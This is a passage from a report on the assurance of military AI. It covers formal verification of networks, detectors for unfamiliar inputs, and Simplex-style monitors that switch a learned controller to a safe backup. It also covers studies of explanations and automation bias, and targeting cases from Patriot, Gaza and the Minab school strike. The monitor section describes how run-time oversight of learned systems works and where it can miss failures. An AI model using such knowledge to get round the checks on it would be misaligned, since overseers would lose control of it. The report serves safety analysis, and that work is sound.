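The size of a network therefore does not reliably predict what tools can prove about it. The tool proved every property that the organisers set for the photograph classifier, which is about the largest network in the competition and larger than the vehicle recogniser. It proved none for the road sign networks, which are far smaller.

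The collision and component networks are the most encouraging for a ministry, because their inputs are measurements. An engineer can write down the correct advice for when another aircraft is close and directly ahead, and a tool can check every combination of speed and angle within those limits. Nobody can define a picture of an ambulance pixel by pixel, so proofs about images usually start from one photograph and cover only small changes to it.

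These changes can be very small. In one set of questions about a robot that recognises objects indoors, the best tool proved in 93 of 100 cases that the label would stay the same when the camera moved. But the movements were as small as 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees, much less than a drone's camera moves between two frames.

A proof of stability also doesn't show that the network uses the right cue. A recogniser that relies on snow to identify tanks will keep its "tank" label when every pixel changes slightly, because the snow is still there. It could therefore be proved stable and still mislabel a snow-covered lorry as a tank.

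Researchers can extend proofs to more realistic changes by adding a second network that makes those changes to the first network's inputs. In the competition, one network slanted images of digits before passing them to a digit recogniser. Tools proved 64 of 72 properties of the recogniser on these images and refuted the other eight. A similar network could add snow to pictures of vehicles, but the proof would cover only the kinds of snow that this network can produce.

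Developers can train a network to make proofs easier, but this makes it somewhat less accurate. Ladner and colleagues list one such network that labels 83.5 per cent of small test pictures correctly. For 66 per cent of the pictures, a tool could prove that the label was correct and would stay correct if each pixel changed by up to 2 steps. When the allowed change was 8 steps, a network trained for it labelled 57 per cent of pictures correctly, and the proof succeeded for 35 per cent.

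The tools can be wrong. The organisers recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from the tool that came fourth and none from the tool that came second, which two researchers had built in two months by having an AI write the code. A longer-term aim of the competition is to require tools to supply proofs that others can check, and a ministry should ask for the same.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

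A recogniser would be safer if it warned the operator when a picture differed too much from those in its training data. The simplest warning is a low confidence figure, but this is unreliable. The Air Force program was about 90 per cent confident but right only a quarter of the time. Delseny and colleagues describe a better method, conformal prediction, which uses a separate set of labelled pictures to calibrate confidence. When the recogniser cannot safely choose one label, it might list several, such as "tank or armoured carrier", and engineers can set how often the list must include the right answer. The guarantee again applies only to pictures like those used for calibration.

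For other detectors, engineers calculate the network's average internal activity for each kind of vehicle in the training pictures. When given a new picture, the program measures how far the network's activity is from the nearest average and shows "unfamiliar" if the distance exceeds a threshold.

Setting the threshold means trading missed warnings against false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 vehicles are of a type absent from the recogniser's training data. The detector flags 70 of them, along with 5 per cent of the other 9,900 (495 vehicles). Only 70 of its 565 warnings, or 12 per cent, are correct, and an operator may soon start to ignore the warnings.

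Some detectors fail in unexpected ways. In 2018 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained models to estimate how typical a picture was of a set of animal and vehicle pictures. The models rated photographs of house numbers as more typical of the set than its own pictures.

Shortcuts are a particular problem for a distance detector, because it relies on the same internal activity as the label. If the network has learned to respond to snow and ignore the vehicle, a lorry in snow will produce activity close to the average for tanks, so the detector will give no warning. It is more likely to flag a picture of a desert or one from a broken camera.

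### A simple controller that takes over

Run-time assurance limits the damage if the learned model fails. In the most common design, the Simplex architecture, a learned controller normally steers the machine while a monitor watches. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the monitor switches to a simple, safe controller when continuing with the learned one would be unsafe.

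Suppose a learned program flies the drone at 20 metres a second towards a hill, and the backup can brake at 4 metres per second squared. The stopping distance is

speed² ÷ (2 × braking) = 400 ÷ 8 = 50 metres

If the monitor checks the distance ten times a second, the drone may travel another 2 metres before the backup takes over, so the monitor must switch at 52 metres or more. Engineers can verify this rule without knowing anything about the learned program.

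If they can guarantee braking of only 2 metres per second squared, the monitor has to switch at 102 metres, and the learned program loses 50 metres of useful space. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses this loss for mobile robots. The paper's design can choose among several backups and recalculates the safe region as conditions change, which gives the learned controller more freedom. It kept the robot safe under deliberately introduced faults.

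*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends such safeguards partly because completely verifying realistic learned systems is still not possible. In its design, the monitor's known failures and thresholds come from testing, so the monitor, like the testing, may miss a failure that nobody foresaw.

Most monitors of this kind also mainly prevent collisions and similar dangers, and do not check whether the vehicle can still complete its task (*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, 2026). A drone might avoid every hill and still use up the battery it needs to return. When many machines operate together, each with its own controller, engineers also have to show that their individually safe actions do not conflict, which *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) calls a substantially harder problem.

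The vehicle recogniser fits the design poorly. A monitor can measure the distance to a hill, but to check a label it would have to recognise the vehicle itself, and no simple verified program can do that. Engineers can instead restrict the effect of a label. A written rule could stop the system from passing on any "armoured carrier" label within 500 metres of a known hospital until a person has checked the picture. This rule would work even if the network relied on snow to choose its labels. It would not protect an ambulance on an open road, where the operator makes the last check.

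## Whether explanations help operators decide better

An explanation can be true and well presented and still not help an operator who has seconds to accept correct labels and reject wrong ones. Researchers have tested explanations on thousands of people, but mostly in low-stakes tasks. The evidence from war comes from disasters in which several things went wrong at once.

### What DARPA's programme found

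From 2017 to 2021, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA ran a programme to develop AI models that were explainable but no less accurate, so that soldiers could "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" them (2016 announcement, quoted in the Lieber Institute article). About a dozen teams took part. Some built tools for analysts who sift through pictures and video, and others for people who supervise autonomous machines. Psychologists contributed a long review of earlier research, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), with an appendix on experiments with human participants.

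*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a study that paired people with AI helpers in a small version of the strategy game StarCraft II. The researchers measured each person's play and beliefs about the AI at three points: playing alone, with the AI, and with the AI after seeing explanations. Players chose when to hand over to the AI, which was good in some situations and poor in others, so they had a strong reason to learn its weaknesses. The researchers were struck by how wrong people's ideas about an AI could be and how hard those ideas were to change.

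David Gunning and colleagues, who managed the programme, summed it up in a 2021 retrospective. About 12,700 people took part in the user studies, some 10,800 of them without a researcher guiding them, for example through online labour markets. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only if the task was hard enough for people to need them, and the effort of reading them could make performance worse. They were most useful when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual.

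That last finding is the best news for a defence ministry. The preference for explanations matters much less. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) studied an AI assistant that taught chess and found that most explanations made users more satisfied, regardless of their quality or correctness. A supplier's report that operators like its explanations is therefore very weak evidence that the explanations are good or correct.

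### Accepting right and wrong advice

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports one of the most careful tests. Online workers judged whether reviews of beers and books were favourable, or answered reasoning questions from the American law school entrance test. They received advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Some saw only the AI's answer and confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words or an argument written by an expert.

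People working with the AI did better than either did alone, but explanations added nothing to this gain. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. The vehicle recogniser could have the same problem. Suppose it labels 100 vehicles, 90 of them correctly, and the operator decides which labels to accept (the figures are illustrative):

| Display | Right labels accepted, of 90 | Wrong labels accepted, of 10 | Operator's mistakes |
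|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 84 | 4 | 6 + 4 = 10 |
| Label with explanation | 88 | 8 | 2 + 8 = 10 |

The operator makes ten mistakes with or without explanations, but accepts twice as many wrong labels when the display shows explanations. If a wrong label can lead to a strike, that display is worse.

One experiment's result might depend on its particular tasks, but in 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. Such losses tended to appear in decision tasks, which include most of what an operator does.

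People working with an AI usually did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. People who are good at a task are presumably also better at knowing when to overrule a machine. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between experiments with and without explanations, or between those that did and did not show the AI's confidence. This comparison is fairly rough, because the experiments also differed in their tasks and displays, and averaging a good kind of explanation with several bad ones could hide its benefit. Labarta, Kulicheva and colleagues (2024), in *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, found that explanation methods differ in how well they help people judge whether an AI's decision is right.

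In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues offered a plausible reason for the mixed results. In five studies with 731 people, an AI suggested the way out of a maze. When the maze was hard and the explanation made the suggestion easy to check, people followed fewer wrong suggestions. When checking the explanation took as much effort as solving the maze, the explanation did not help. On this account, people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, and an explanation improves decisions if it makes checking easier.

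For the recogniser, an outline around the supposed turret might pass this test, because the operator can glance at that part of the picture and see whether it shows a turret or a pile of crates. A bar chart of the network's 20 most important features would probably fail because the operator can't check any of them, even though the chart could be as faithful to the network's calculation as the outline.

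### Automation bias, and the limits of the laboratory

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, affects professionals too. In a simulator study that Kathleen Mosier and colleagues published in 1998, airline pilots received a false engine fire warning while the other instruments showed a healthy engine. Every pilot who got the warning shut the engine down, and some later remembered other signs of fire that had never appeared.

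Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied automation bias in a military setting in 2024, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could change their answer after a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst. Those who knew least about AI were slightly reluctant to follow it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Participants also responded to how competent the adviser was said to be. A short course on AI that leaves out how the system fails could therefore make recruits more likely to trust the system too much.

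The nine-country sample came from the general public, and few published experiments have tested explanations on serving soldiers. Research on users is limited even in civilian fields. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) examined 97 papers that tested explanations on people and still found such evaluations rather sparse.

Laboratory tasks differ from combat in ways that could bias the results in either direction. Trained operators know their task better than online workers and may spot more errors, but they may also be exhausted, frightened or under orders to keep up the pace. In combat, an enemy may also use decoys to deceive the system, which does not happen in an experiment on beer reviews.

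Errors are also far more common in most experiments than in operational use. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered pictures for a target. People missed 7 per cent of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when one picture in a hundred did. An operator whose recogniser gets one label in a hundred wrong may therefore miss a far larger share of its errors than a volunteer who has just watched it fail on one picture in six.

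### The Patriot shootings of 2003

American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, one battery hit a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, another hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Patriot's software classified aircraft and missiles by written rules about speed, height and angle of flight, so engineers could fully explain its classifications.

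The British board of inquiry found that the system had mistaken the descending Tornado for an anti-radiation missile. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had lost power. The battery's communications gear was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture. They had about a minute to decide. They had trained to recognise threats in general, but had too little training in identifying false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had held their fire, the Tornado's changing path would probably have led the system to reclassify it.

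The screen could have shown an accurate explanation, that a fast object was descending towards the radar and had not answered the query, but this would have given the crew one more reason to fire. They did not know how often a friendly aircraft coming home to land fits that description. Suppose the rule flags one friendly flight in 5,000, and 20,000 such flights pass while the enemy fires one real missile. Four of the five alerts will then be false, although the explanation of each is true. The board concluded that the rule was too broad because its designers had based it on missiles from around the world instead of those Iraq was known to have.

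The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and published a summary in 2005. Patriot had engaged nine ballistic missiles successfully. The board criticised the identification equipment, which had performed poorly, and the largely automatic operating method, in which operators were trained to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training.

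### Target nomination in Gaza

Israel's forces used a software system called Habsora, or "the Gospel", to propose targets in Gaza. According to Israeli officials' figures cited in the Lieber Institute article, it raised the number of sites available for attack from 50 a year to over 100 a day.

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported on a second system, Lavender, in *+972 Magazine*, citing six unnamed intelligence officers. They said it scored Gaza's residents on how likely they were to belong to an armed group and at one stage marked up to 37,000 as suspects. After the army checked a sample and found about 90 per cent of the names correct, officers approved names with little further checking. One described spending about 20 seconds on each, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

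The Israeli military disputes this. It denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions. Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement because the files are secret.

If the officers are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 names were wrong. The reported grounds for suspicion included being in a chat group with a known militant and changing phones often. An officer who saw "changed phones four times" beside a name could have asked whether the man was a militant or had lost his home. The explanation would have made checking much easier, but only for an officer with more than 20 seconds and permission to reject the name. The military's account is that analysts already looked at the intelligence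 behind each name. If so, an explanation would mostly have saved them time.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, though other counts differ somewhat. The mission concluded that two American cruise missiles had hit the school.

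The US government has not accepted responsibility. A preliminary US assessment found that the United States was "likely" responsible but had not meant to hit a school, according to CBS News' *U.S. "likely" responsible for deadly bombing at girls' school in Iran*. The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

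American forces used AI in the campaign. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that senior officials said they relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. The system is a platform that brings data together. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* distinguishes it from the wider Project Maven, which also develops programs that recognise targets in images.

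What Maven did with this target is not established. The fullest account comes from officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon review, who spoke to Bloomberg. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises their account. According to the officials, staff entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and the site came out as a recommended target for the first day. The table compares their main allegations with the public evidence.

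| Allegation | Public evidence | What could have exposed the error |
|---|---|---|
| **Outdated intelligence:** databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. | Satellite pictures show walls separating the school from the base by 2017 and playground markings in 2018. The school had a website. | The date of the last check, shown beside the target |
| **Missed warning:** an analyst noted changes from 2019 onwards, in a system with no connection to the main targeting database. | None | A connection between the two systems |
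| **Over-reliance on AI:** some staff expected Maven to flag stale records and contradictions. | None | Training in what Maven did not check |

Bloomberg reports that the people who built the target list never received the analyst's notes, whereas some other reports say the military ignored warnings.

According to Torpey, a Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company is not responsible for the data in the system or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that no evidence pointed to its software. Maven reportedly also ran Anthropic's language model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News, in *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon*, that Claude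 did not draw up target lists in Iran.

These statements and the allegation of over-reliance could all be true, because the allegation concerns how the decision-makers used the software. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former officials who blamed the human work of gathering intelligence and analysing satellite images. Their explanation is also consistent with Bloomberg's later account, since some people could have let the record go out of date and others could then have assumed that the software had checked it. American forces had made comparable mistakes before. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with strikes in Afghanistan on a medical facility in 2015 and on a misidentified group in 2021.

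A better explanation of Maven's ranking would probably not have saved the school. If the program ranked the site highly because the database listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility, even a faithful explanation would have repeated the database's mistake. Reviewers needed to know how old the record was. A program that compares satellite pictures could also have flagged the new walls. Albergotti's sources say reviewers could have requested such a comparison if they had noticed anything odd, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

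Since the strike, Palantir has added functions that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and they have reportedly caught some already. They will also give staff a better reason to expect a warning, so staff may be even less likely to question errors that the functions miss. The force should measure how many planted errors the functions catch and tell every reviewer the figure.

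Investigators cannot ask for an explanation if nobody recorded whether software was involved. Airwars reports that after a man died in the American strikes on Iraq and Syria in February 2024, a military spokesperson said they could not tell whether specific strikes had relied on machine learning.

### Confidence figures and warnings

A confidence figure is useful if it matches accuracy. Engineers call a recogniser calibrated if about 80 per cent of the labels it shows at 80 per cent confidence are correct, and likewise for every other level. In 2020 Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy tested confidence figures by asking people to predict strangers' incomes with an AI's help. Seeing the AI's confidence helped people rely on it when it was likely to be right, but seeing an explanation of each prediction did not. Their predictions were no more accurate overall, because they had little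 knowledge of their own to add when the AI's confidence was low.

In a 2006 simulator study by John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter, 30 pilots flew through icing conditions with an automated adviser. Pilots who saw continually updated information about the adviser's confidence had fewer stalls and were more likely to reverse a response that was not working. Their task was closer to a military operator's job than the tasks in most research on explanations.

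A single accuracy figure can still mislead when conditions change. In 2024 Pentagon data quoted by Air Force Times, Maven's accuracy in identifying objects was roughly 60 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. The system may have improved since. In a 2007 review of experiments, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon concluded that a diagnostic aid that is right less than about 70 per cent of the time tends to be worse than no aid. The two accuracy measures are not quite the same, but the findings suggest that a display should drop its labels in fog rather than show them with a low number attached.

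Warnings about unfamiliar inputs work only if operators take them seriously. James Bliss and colleagues found in 1995 that most people respond to an alarm about as often as it is genuine. In the earlier example of a detector for unfamiliar vehicles, the detector flagged 70 of the 100 vehicles that were new to the network, but only 12 per cent of all its warnings were correct. An operator who acted on 12 per cent of the warnings would catch about eight of those 70 vehicles. Engineers could reduce the number of warnings an operator has to judge by issuing them only when the network's label might lead to a strike.

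### Training on failures, and time to check

Operators learn more from seeing a system fail than from being told that it can. In a 2008 study, Elin Bahner and colleagues trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. The aid gave half of them some wrong diagnoses during training, while the other half were only told that it could make mistakes. The first group later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely.

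For the vehicle recogniser, instructors could collect its real mistakes and have every operator work through them, with a new collection after each update. Wood feared that explanations would give operators false confidence, and this practice is the most direct remedy. It can continue while the recogniser is in use. Airport scanners occasionally insert pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags to keep screeners alert and show supervisors what the screeners miss. A force could similarly insert wrong labels during routine patrols, provided the software removes them before anyone can act on them.

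A display can also make people think before they see the machine's answer. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues gave 199 people an AI adviser for choosing healthier ingredients in meals. Some participants had to make their own choice before seeing the advice, wait for it, or ask for it. They followed fewer wrong suggestions than people who received the advice with an explanation, but they liked these designs less. A ministry that chooses displays by asking operators what they prefer may therefore pick one that leads them to follow more wrong advice.

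All of this takes time, and speed is often the reason for buying the system. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the time available to review targets in the Iran war was exceedingly small. But the time a force can spare depends on the target. A Patriot crew that believes a missile is heading for its radar has a minute at most, while a strike on a building that has been on a target list for years can usually wait another day.

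At ten minutes each, checking the 1,000 targets of the war's first day would take only 167 hours, or about one working day for 21 people. Torpey reports that Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and that nobody on the Pentagon's remaining teams reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the answer afterwards. Reviewers who never find out which of the targets they approved were wrong will not learn when to doubt the next one, even if they are given a confidence figure or an explanation.
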